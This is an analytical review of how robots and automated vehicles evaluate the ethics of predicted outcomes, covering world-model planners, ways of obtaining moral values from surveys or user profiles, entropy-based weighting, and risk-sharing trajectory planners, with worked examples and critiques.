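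When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful agents lost 19% of theirs. Five randomly placed hazard zones would cover about 18% of the grid on average, allowing for overlaps, so the losses are about what one would expect if these two agents abandoned every assigned victim inside a hazard zone. The norm against entering fires and floods, which can protect a rescuer, seems here to have excluded the people in the most danger.

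The dutiful agent's commitment is also questionable. It would refuse a detour that saved two other people if this meant losing the person its user had named. Human rescuers have reason to stick to their assignments because a colleague may be relying on them to cover a particular person. But this simulation has no colleagues, so the commitment matters only because the user gave the order.

Unlike the motion simulators, the planner can treat a rescue as one part of a longer task and return to its assignment afterwards. The NAO lacked the dutiful agent's check when it saved the slower of two proxy humans, even though the slower one could have waited. The 2019 robot's planner could propose only places to stand in a person's way, whereas this planner can propose fetching any victim it finds nearby.

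In exchange, the planner relies on a much simpler world, where the agent faces no sensor errors or unpredictable people and loads victims instantly. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also acknowledge that their repair rules refer explicitly to victims, hazards and rescues, so engineers would have to write new ones for any other job.

### Simulators that learn from data

A learned simulator, usually called a world model, learns how the world works from recordings of what the robot sensed, what it did, and what it sensed next. With causal graphs and task planners, somebody has to write this down. Given the current camera images and a proposed movement, a world model predicts what will happen next. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes earlier work by Finn and colleagues that used predicted images to choose a robot's actions.

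Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, combined a world model with a second model that judges the predictions. Their system, called FOREWARN, controlled a Franka robot arm in three tasks: picking up a cup, picking up a bag of crisps, and moving a fork into a bowl. It chooses a movement in four steps:

1. A control program trained on 100 human demonstrations per task proposes 100 movements, which the software groups into six candidates.
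2. The world model predicts the result of each candidate over 64 time steps, or about four seconds. The prediction is a series of compact numerical summaries instead of images.
3. A vision-language model, which normally takes images and text as input, converts each prediction into a sentence, such as one stating that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
4. The same model reads the six sentences and the user's instruction, then picks the best candidate.

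These four stages are the same as in the Bristol robots, but each uses learned software. The researchers trained the world model on 300 recordings per task, including failures, because it has to predict bad outcomes as well as good ones. They also wrote the descriptions used to teach the vision-language model to interpret the predictions.

The researchers compared FOREWARN with the control program alone, with a vision-language model that had no world model, and with a classifier that used the world model but had learned only to separate success from failure. They also changed the instructions. For example, they told the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so it should grasp the rim instead. The table shows the success rates.

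| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| No world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Success classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues report 20 trials for each figure, although their error margins match those expected for 10. The individual percentages are rough with either 10 or 20 trials, but the gap between FOREWARN and the classifier under new instructions is too large and consistent to be noise.

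This gap supports the 2014 decision to keep prediction separate from evaluation. The classifier had learned the values of the original task along with its outcomes, so it kept choosing the handle when the handle was oily. FOREWARN's predictions did not rank the grasps, so a new sentence was enough to change its choice. This is convenient for users, but it also means that somebody could redirect the robot without editing code, whereas in the shell game that required a code change.

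FOREWARN takes much longer to evaluate outcomes than the e-puck's consequence engine did. It predicts six outcomes in 0.1 s, but needs 3.6 s to describe and compare them. This delay is acceptable for picking up a cup, but may be too long around people, since a person walking at normal speed covers 4 or 5 m in that time.

The evaluating model can also misread a correct prediction. In one test, the researchers judged that 82% of the descriptions for the cup and the bag matched what happened. When they gave the system the real outcomes instead of predicted ones, this rose only to 85%. They attribute the system's main failures to the world model's imprecise predictions, but most of the errors in this test remained even with the real outcomes.

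FOREWARN also chooses only among movements that the control program proposes, and it cannot detect when none of them is suitable. The 2019 ethical layer checked for this and requested more options.

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes VINE, a system that improves a physical robot's choices by predicting each possible plan's chance of success. In one test, it folded a towel before putting it in a cabinet because it predicted that this would work better than putting it in directly. With objects in colour arrangements it had not seen before, it succeeded 65% of the time with a sponge (55% for the baseline) and 55% with a towel (30% for the baseline).

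*World Action Planner* (2026) addresses the reality gap. The researchers took a world model trained on simulated tasks and briefly trained it on 10 failed attempts by the real robot. The model could then predict successful placements of a can, including a purple can that was not in the extra training data. The full system scored 70 and 60 in the two real-robot tests, while a vision-language planner without the world model scored 10 in both.

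These researchers measure whether the robot completes its task, and they don't present their robots as ethical. Wu and colleagues come closest, since they also want the arm to behave safely and respect the user's preferences. One of their examples of bad behaviour is a robot putting its gripper inside a guest's cup of water. But their predictions don't include people, and all the values come from the user's instruction. The method could evaluate harm to people only if the world model could predict it.

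Learned simulators remove the need to write equations for things like a soft bag, and *World Action Planner* shows that a few recordings can adapt one to a real scene. But learned simulators also make the robot harder to check. An engineer can read a straight-line prediction or a causal graph and see its assumptions, whereas a world model's assumptions are spread across its learned parameters. FOREWARN's sentences help by describing the prediction, but they don't explain it.

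Learning to predict harm is also difficult. FOREWARN and *World Action Planner* both learned from failures that did no more damage than crushing a bag of crisps or dropping a can. Researchers cannot let a robot fail to save 10 people to improve its predictions. Accident footage or simulations might provide some of the data, but simulated people would again behave according to somebody's assumptions.

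## 2019–2026: Whose values the robot's evaluation should use

A robot that predicts outcomes accurately still needs a way to judge how much each one matters. In the Bristol experiments, the designers made that judgment, for instance by setting the constants in the NAO's desirability score by hand.

Designers still supply the values in much newer work. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, offer 98 simulated dilemmas for testing software agents, and score each agent against a ranked list of norms that a designer has written. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills him but saves the five. One norm is to minimise deaths, and the other is not to harm anyone by pushing. The score is a weighted sum in which, for this example, the higher-ranked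 norm counts 200 times as much as the lower. Working it out for each action gives:

| Agent's action | Deaths | Score if "no pushing" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Swapping the two norms makes the worst action the best, so the benchmark can measure whether an agent follows a ranking but not whether the ranking is right. Other researchers have tried to take the values from the public, from the robot's users, or from the simulation itself.

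### What people blame robots for

A designer who wants to follow public opinion first has to know whether people expect the same conduct from robots as from humans. Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems (2023), in *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image?*, say that work on ethical robots tacitly assumes that people do.

An early study suggested that the assumption is false. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 participants across two online experiments to judge a human or a robot who could save four people from a runaway train by redirecting it, which would kill one other person. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to redirect the train, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought that a human was permitted to redirect the train, but blamed a human more for doing so than for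 doing nothing.

This result is consistent with public support for consequentialist robots but can't establish it. As Scheutz and Malle point out, the story emphasised that the one death was a side effect of saving the others. A robot that followed the doctrine of double effect, one of HERA's principles, could therefore also redirect the train, so participants who approved may have wanted either kind of robot.

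The result also depends on what the robot looks like. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz reported three more studies that supported the difference between robots and humans. According to Wächter and Lindner's summary, people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving the train alone than for redirecting it, but blamed humans and humanoid robots more for redirecting it. On this evidence, people might want an e-puck to redirect the train and a NAO not to, even if the two robots ran the same software. A designer who copied these judgments might therefore have to change a robot's values when its appearance changed.

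Other studies have found some of the same pattern. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both the United States and Japan put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), the robot only gave advice. The table shows the average blame.

| Advice | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
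|---|---|---|
| Act | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Do nothing | 3.39 | 5.26 |

The study found very strong evidence that people blame a robot more than a human for advising inaction. The comparison between robot and human was inconclusive for advice to act. The comparison between the two kinds of robot advice was also inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish that people blame robots more for advising inaction than for advising action.

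Yuyan Zhang and colleagues got a different result in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which compared how people judged a human and an AI agent in three experiments. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants in the trolley dilemma blamed the AI more than the human whatever it chose, and rated action and inaction about the same.

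Other dilemmas reverse the 2015 pattern. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a study of a sea-rescue dilemma in which two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers one innocent person. People disapproved if a rescue robot saved the two drunk people instead of the innocent one, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. The review also reports that people accepted human carers forcing medication on a patient in some circumstances, but did not accept machines doing so, even when the consequences were identical.

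Across more than 80 experiments covered in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people tended to judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This pattern fits a consequentialist robot better than people's responses to any single dilemma do, but it doesn't show which outcomes people count or how much weight they give them. In the sea rescue, they apparently cared who had caused the accident, which none of the Bristol scores represents. People also assigned blame in individual stories whose outcomes they knew, whereas the robot needs values it can apply to uncertain predictions in cases nobody has described to the public.

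### Selecting rules for a care robot by survey

A more direct approach is to ask people what a particular robot should be allowed to do. Vanderelst and Willems did this for a hypothetical care robot whose patient, Annie, refuses her medicine. They explained beforehand that if most respondents agreed, it might be possible to design a robot with agreed-on ethical behaviour, but if the answers varied widely, users might have to tune their robots substantially before deployment.

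The online survey listed 12 possible responses, six about Annie's privacy and six about her autonomy. They ranged from accepting her refusal to telling her doctor or physically restraining her. Respondents ranked the responses by how much they violated her rights, then marked which ones they found permissible for each of eight non-fatal illnesses. The illnesses varied in severity from 0.003 to 0.778 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. Of the 304 people who completed the survey, the researchers kept 223, all apparently in the United States, after removing those who failed control questions or whose internet addresses raised doubts.

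Respondents agreed only moderately on the rankings. On a measure called Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they reached 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. They did better on what was permissible: for about half of the combinations of response and illness, agreement exceeded 75%. Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules from these areas of agreement:

- Always repeat the request to take the medicine.
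- Never restrain the patient.
- Always take some action if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
- If the illness is severe, record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person, or both.
- Never limit the autonomy of a patient with a less severe illness.

The researchers consider the method promising, and the rules are concrete enough to program. However, they wanted rules that nearly everyone accepts, and 75% agreement means that a quarter of respondents did not agree. Respondents also agreed mostly on the easy choices. For the most severe illnesses, they were divided over restrictions on autonomy short of restraint and over the most invasive breaches of privacy. The robot most needs a rule for those cases, because they are where Annie's health and her rights conflict most.

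The respondents' median age was 34 and few worked in health care, although the method is meant to draw on patients, families and health professionals. Vanderelst and Willems expect more agreement about a real robot in a specific setting. They point to a European survey in which more than half of respondents wanted to ban robots from care, while studies of care robots in use have generally found positive attitudes. That is plausible, but seeing the robot would resolve only the disagreements that come from imagining different robots, not those about how much Annie's freedom matters compared with her health.

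The survey also produced a different kind of value from the ones the Bristol robots used. "Never restrain the patient" applies regardless of what the robot predicts will happen to her, so it is a duty rather than a weight on an outcome. If people's answers come in this form, a robot that only adds up consequences can't represent them faithfully.

### Letting each user set a profile

A robot that follows a rule most people accept will also apply it to a patient who rejects it. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) avoids a common rule by letting each user state their own priorities. The robot consults these when one user interrupts its work for another.

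In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy. Both have filled in an "ethical profile" in an app, ranking from 1 to 5 how much precedence the robot should give to various groups of people.

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
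| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The ranks apply to everyone, so Bob's rank of 4 for elderly people covers him and any other elderly person. The robot also needs information about which conditions are true of each user. Users declare some conditions, and the robot infers others from its sensors or from background information.

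The robot then negotiates with itself, speaking for each user in turn. An offer consists of a user's goal and some of the conditions that apply to them. The robot judges the offer by the ranks of the user who receives it. If $r_R(c)$ is the receiver's rank for condition $c$, $C_S$ the conditions the sender has disclosed so far, and $C_R$ all the conditions that apply to the receiver, the utility of the offer is

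$$U=\sum_{c\in C_S} r_R(c)-\sum_{c\in C_R} r_R(c).$$

The negotiation proceeds as follows:

1. The robot makes an offer for the interrupting user, disclosing one condition.
2. If $U>0$, the receiver accepts and the sender gets the robot.
3. Otherwise, the two users swap roles and the robot makes a counter-offer. Each user's next offer discloses one more condition.
4. If a user has nothing left to disclose, the negotiation ends without agreement and the robot falls back on a built-in rule, such as first come, first served.

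Bob's offer discloses that he is elderly. By Alice's ranks this is worth 2, while her child and urgency are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so $U=-5$ and she rejects the offer. If her counter-offer discloses the child, this is worth 5 by Bob's ranks and his being elderly is worth 4, so $U=1$. Bob then accepts and the robot stays with Alice. Legal requirements and certain emergencies override this procedure.

Reichert and colleagues tested this only in software, using a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, that drove to one of two rooms to show whose request had won. They invented 10 users, worked out by hand who should win in each of the 45 possible pairs, and ran each pair twice so that each user interrupted once. The program gave the expected answer in all 90 cases. In separate timing tests without the simulated robot, a decision took about 1.0 s with 10 ranked groups and 1.4–1.6 s with 100. Starting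 the components for the second user took about 1 s of that time.

The 90 correct answers confirm that the program carries out the procedure, but no real users took part, so the answers are not evidence that users would accept the results.

### When users want different things

A profile is most useful if it helps when people's values conflict. Working through the procedure for two users with one condition each suggests that it doesn't:

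| How the two users rank their conditions | Who gets the robot |
|---|---|
| Both rank the same person's condition higher | That person |
| Each ranks their own condition higher | The current user, because neither accepts and the default is first come, first served |
| Each ranks the other's condition higher | The interrupting user, because the robot makes that user's offer first |

The profiles determine the result only in the first row, where the users agree. In the other two rows, the result depends on who arrived first. Reichert and colleagues report that swapping who interrupted never changed the winner in their tests, which suggests that none of their pairs disagreed in this way.

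Users could also exploit the procedure. An elderly man who gives elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1 would almost never have to give up a robot he was already using. He couldn't take a robot from somebody else this way, because that depends on the other person's ranks. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate. They suggest checking some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that somebody is late for a flight, but such checks wouldn't detect a selfish ranking.

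With three users, agreement within every pair isn't enough. Suppose Ann is elderly, Ben has a small child and Cara is disabled, and they rank these groups as follows:

| | Elderly | Small child | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ranks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's ranks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cara's ranks | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Ann and Ben both put Ben ahead of Ann, Ben and Cara both put Cara ahead of Ben, and Cara and Ann both put Ann ahead of Cara. Whoever the robot serves, that person and one of the others agree that the other has a better claim. This is a version of Condorcet's paradox, a standard problem in voting theory. The 2019 proofs could safely assume that distances contain no such cycles, but people's preferences can. Reichert and colleagues suggest handling larger groups by running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, but they leave the rule for combining them to future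 work.

Adding up ranks also lets several minor considerations outweigh a major one, as in the 2015 model. Alice gives her highest rank, 5, to people with health conditions, but a disabled elderly person in a hurry would score 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 in her profile and go first.

Reichert and colleagues describe their utility function as inspired by utilitarianism, but their robot compares the kinds of people who are asking. It doesn't predict what would happen to Bob if he waited, or whether it could take Alice to the bathroom and come back in two minutes. The designers still choose which groups appear in the app, which of them matter for each goal, and what happens when nobody agrees. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers may build in their own ethics this way, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users.

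### Weights calculated from entropy

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose having software calculate the weights during the simulation, without asking anyone. A military commander's computer may simulate too many situations for people to judge every ethical trade-off. People would choose the ethical measures beforehand and select from a few final options afterwards. Akay et al. add that an autonomous system could use the same method in its own simulations to decide, for example, whether to fire at a target.

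The software simulates each course of action $m$ in many situations. For each ethical attribute $r$, it calculates the average utility, which it later uses to score the action, and the variance $v(m,r)$, which it uses only to set the weights. It first works out each action's share of the variance, and then the entropy of those shares:

$$p(m,r)=\frac{v(m,r)}{\sum_i v(i,r)},\qquad H(r)=-\sum_m p(m,r)\log p(m,r).$$

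An attribute's weight is its entropy divided by the total entropy of all attributes. Entropy here measures how evenly the variance is spread across actions. It is zero if one action has all the variance and highest if every action has the same share.

Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute with similar variance for all courses of action gives the decision-maker little information and should get a low weight. But their formula gives such an attribute the highest possible entropy, and therefore a high weight.

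They also propose two variants. One gives an attribute more weight the further the shares are from those a human expert expected. The other compares each attribute's entropy with that of the other attributes. They tried all three methods on an invented example with two scenarios in which an autonomous weapon might operate. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of engaging, and "proportionality" for how far ethics permits it. Force protection has an average utility of 15 in scenario 1 and 8 in scenario 2, while proportionality has 4 and 10.

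| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Score, scenario 1 | Score, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference from other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks first whenever force protection has a weight above 6/13, or about 0.46, so where to use the weapon depends on the choice of formula. Akay and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that human judgment should be part of the calculation.

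However, the variant that includes the expert doesn't do this well. Force protection got a weight of only 0.07 because the expert had predicted its variance almost correctly, and a perfect prediction would have given it a weight of zero. The expert also can't tell the software that proportionality matters more than force protection, because the numbers describe only how each attribute's variance is divided between the scenarios. With two attributes, the third method gives them equal weights whatever the data, because both equal $H(1)+H(2)-1$.

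Better formulas could fix these faults, but using variation to determine moral importance would still need a justification. Akay and colleagues suggest that if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should count for less. If casualties are the same for every option, their weight can't affect the ranking. But if one option reliably kills 100 people and another reliably kills 10, casualties vary little within each option, even though the difference between the options is the most important fact about them.

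Akay and colleagues concede that this kind of importance differs from the importance people assign. They answer that the decision-maker has already approved the measures and their ranges, so human values enter through the utilities. If so, a plain sum of the utilities would already reflect those values, and further weighting would change the balance that the decision-maker approved.

The calculated weights also depend on human choices, because somebody designs the program that generates the situations. Adding more situations with crowds near the target could change the variance of proportionality, and so its weight, without anyone deciding that civilians matter more or less. When weights come from a survey, a user's profile or the human feedback that some researchers use for automated vehicles, there are at least people whose judgments can be questioned. With the calculated weights, the commander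 still makes the final choice, but only among options kept by a search that those weights guided.

Entropy seems better suited to choosing which situations to simulate next, which is close to the automated testing that Akay and colleagues mainly have in mind. If a measure of harm varies widely for one action, it makes sense to run more simulations of that action, however much weight the harm deserves.

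## 2020–2026: Automated vehicles that weigh collision harm

Even after someone has decided how much each outcome matters, an automated vehicle has to apply those values to collisions that will probably never happen. The Bristol robots treated each predicted outcome as certain, so if the simulation showed the proxy human reaching the hole, the robot scored that outcome as a fall. A car passing a cyclist can't do this, because almost every path it could take carries a small chance of a crash. Its planner has to multiply a collision's probability by the collision's severity, as in the expected-utility formula that Cloos proposed for the Utilibot.

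The planner also decides who bears the risk. The e-puck had to choose which of two proxy humans to go to, but a car between a truck and a cyclist can divide a small risk between its passengers and the cyclist in any proportion by moving closer to the truck or further from it. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise total risk but preferred ones that put their own safety first. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to build cars that favour their passengers, although EU legislation from August 2022 forbids fully automated vehicles from treating people outside the vehicle as less important than people inside.

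The most fully described attempt to share this risk explicitly is the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and a journal article in 2023. The paper cites an earlier consequentialist design, a 2020 controller by Wang and colleagues that used lexicographic optimisation, a strict ordering of aims like the ranked rules of 2019. The TUM planner mostly uses a weighted sum instead.

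### How the planner calculates risk

Ten times a second, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path drops out of the top level if, for example, it exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk".
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that contains any.
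4. It starts to follow the cheapest path, then plans again.

For road user $i$ and path $u$, the risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, taken at the most dangerous moment $t$:

$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t).$$

Geisslinger and colleagues use the maximum over time because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent, so adding them would be wrong. The disadvantage is that two seconds of steady danger count the same as an instant of the same danger.

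The probability comes from a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely movement, with a bell-shaped spread of alternatives around it. The harm comes from a formula for how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. It starts from the relative speed $w$ of the two road users, which depends on how fast each is going and on the angle between their directions of travel. Each then takes a share of $w$ that grows with the other's mass $m$, so road user A's change of speed in a collision with B is

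$$\Delta v_A=w\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}.$$

Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg including the bicycle and is riding in the same direction at 5 m/s. Their relative speed is 5 m/s, so the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s.

An S-shaped curve then converts the change of speed and the area of impact into a harm value between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this curve to US crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The value represents the probability of serious injury or death, so $R_i$ is roughly the chance that the path leaves the person seriously hurt or dead. They chose not to distinguish the two outcomes because they did not want to rule on whether death is always worse than a lifelong injury. They also left out age and gender, in line with official ethics guidelines.

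### Four rules for sharing the risk

If the planner has fully valid paths, it adds up their costs for risk, comfort and progress. If it has none, it considers only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R.$$

- The Bayes principle, $J_B$, is the average of everyone's risk. This is the utilitarian term.
- The equality principle, $J_E$, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
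- The maximin principle, $J_M=(\max_i H_i)^\gamma$, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent $\gamma\ge 1$ shrinks this term, which would otherwise swamp the others because it isn't multiplied by a small probability.
- The responsibility principle, $J_R$, is a discount. Each person gets a number $r_i$ from 0 to just below 1, and the planner gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

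The preprint's formula for the discount seems to be wrong, because it adds up the values of $r_iR_i$ without dividing by the number of road users, whereas the Bayes term is an average. With five road users, raising one person's risk by 1 point would add 0.2 points to the average but subtract 0.3 points if $r_i$ were 0.3, so endangering that person would improve a plan's score. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner never tries to do this without some benefit, so they presumably meant to divide both terms. Even the corrected version needs facts that a car can't observe. Their example is that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing for her life.

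The principles can lead to different paths. Suppose a car has a cyclist on its right and trucks on its left and behind it. The probabilities and harms below are invented, and the example ignores the truck drivers because a collision would hardly hurt them.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right | 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.1% | 2% × 0.5 = 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.5 |
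| Move left | 3% × 0.3 = 0.9% | 0.8% × 0.5 = 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.5 |
| Brake | 6% × 0.2 = 1.2% | 1% × 0.3 = 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Minimising total risk means choosing "keep right", which leaves the cyclist with ten times the passenger's risk. Protecting whoever has the highest risk means choosing "move left", because nobody's risk then exceeds 0.9%. The equality principle also leads to "move left".

Under the maximin principle, the planner chooses "brake", even though this path has the highest total risk and the highest individual risk. Geisslinger and colleagues take the principle from the philosopher John Rawls and describe it as giving priority to the worst-off, but their formula guards against the worst crash, however improbable, rather than protecting the person most likely to be hurt.

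The planner can take any of the three paths, depending on the values chosen for $\gamma$ and for the weights of the three principles in the combined cost. With equal weights, it brakes if $\gamma$ is 1 and moves left if $\gamma$ is 10. If $\gamma$ stays at 10 and the weights are 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, it keeps right.

### What 2,000 simulated scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and with a standard planner that ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the tests left out the responsibility principle.

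These first tests used equal weights. Geisslinger then took the weights listed above from an online survey. Each of its nine questions asked respondents to choose between two ways of distributing risk without knowing which road user they would be. After he removed people who answered too quickly, 247 respondents remained, mostly young men and mostly from Germany. For 81% of them, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. The weights are averages of widely varying preferences, and Geisslinger calls them a compromise rather than a consensus.

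He repeated the simulations with these weights and also tested each principle alone. The table shows the sum of the harm values for all the collisions, so a total of 15 means about 15 expected serious injuries.

| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
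| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the standard one and more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, probably because a car that avoids crashes to reduce its own risk also protects the other party.

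The combined principles then cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by another 56% while hardly changing the total. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from vulnerable people to the automated car. However, most of the harm shifted to people in other vehicles. Their harm, calculated by subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the harm to all other road users, rose from 3.16 to 4.23, about twice the increase for the automated car's own passengers.

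The results support considering risk more strongly than they support combining several principles. The Bayes principle alone caused slightly less total harm than the combination and only 0.08 more to pedestrians and cyclists, a small fraction of one serious injury. The equality principle alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best but caused about a third more total harm than the combination, possibly because a planner can reduce inequality by endangering whoever is safer without helping anyone else. The maximin principle alone did little better than ignoring risk.

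The maximum acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between selfish and combined principles did. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. In one example, the car overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic when it had no limit, but stayed behind the scooter when the limit was 1 in 10 million. The limit works like a rule ranked above the weighted sum, because the planner cannot choose a path that exceeds it, however much faster, while an acceptable path exists.

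These figures can't be used to predict injuries in real traffic, because many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous and a car that braked could be hit from behind by a vehicle whose simulated driver didn't react. Such rear-end collisions may also be why the stricter limit of 1 in a million led to more harm (12.73) than the limit of 1 in 100,000.

### Criticism and later tests

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the debate in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, reporting the objections that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The first objection fits the maximin term well. The second applies to any set of several principles.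 Weights are one way to settle such conflicts, but the ethical decision then lies mostly in the choice of weights.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own criticism that the 2023 planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in front of her. The planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has the car's exact planned path, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

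They say that the earlier planner does not account for such asymmetry in knowledge or severity. They are right about knowledge, but the planner does account for severity, because its harm formula gives the cyclist and the driver very different values for the same collision.

Their own planner estimates how uncertain other drivers are about its movements. It then minimises the risk from its own perspective ("egoistic"), from the others' perspective ("altruistic"), or the average of the two ("collective"). They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios, 80% of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised its own car's risk by 7.5–8.7%, reduced each other road user's risk by 8.4–22.3%, and covered nearly the same distance. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it greatly endangered its own car.

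In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed others could predict its movements well. When it assumed they couldn't, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

This is sensible driving, but the percentages measure the planner's own estimates, not injuries. A collision between two cars is a single event, so it can't happen more often to one than to the other. The drivers differ in what they know, which can affect the collision because a surprised driver may brake too late or swerve. The simulation didn't include such reactions, since the other vehicles followed fixed paths. The researchers also set the drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could predict it are still at an early stage.

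Neither group reports using its planner to drive a real car in these studies. TUM (2023) announced that it would test the 2023 planner on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. Geisslinger's thesis, which the university accepted in April 2024, still lists that test as future work.

On a single laptop processor core, the thesis's prototype was too slow to replan every 100 ms, as the planner is supposed to. It needed about 2.7 ms per path, plus 107 ms to predict the other road users' movements, so a cycle with only 25 paths would take about 175 ms. Faster code and parallel processing could probably bring this down to 100 ms. Almost all the extra time goes into estimating risk, and applying the ethical principles accounts for only about 0.1% of it.

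### The Ethical Decision Head

Geisslinger took three weights from a survey and wrote the principles himself. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead trained a vehicle's software on people's judgments, without giving it any principles, to choose an action when braking can't prevent a collision. In each of 200 scenarios, described by 40 numbers such as speeds and pedestrian counts, the software chooses whether to maintain course, swerve left or swerve right.

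They trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two raters saw pairs of simulated outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A "reward model" learned to give each action a score $R$ that predicted these choices, using the formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The software then learned to choose actions with high rewards. The reward model supplied 70% of the reward, and built-in safety rules supplied the rest.

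Mbrice and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a codebook, not with the human raters. For the utilitarian version, the codebook's correct answer is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. After training on human feedback, the software chose this action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). The researchers report that it chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios. When they rewarded the software directly instead of using raters, accuracy peaked at 90.3% during training. This can't be a score on the same 40 scenarios, because 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%.

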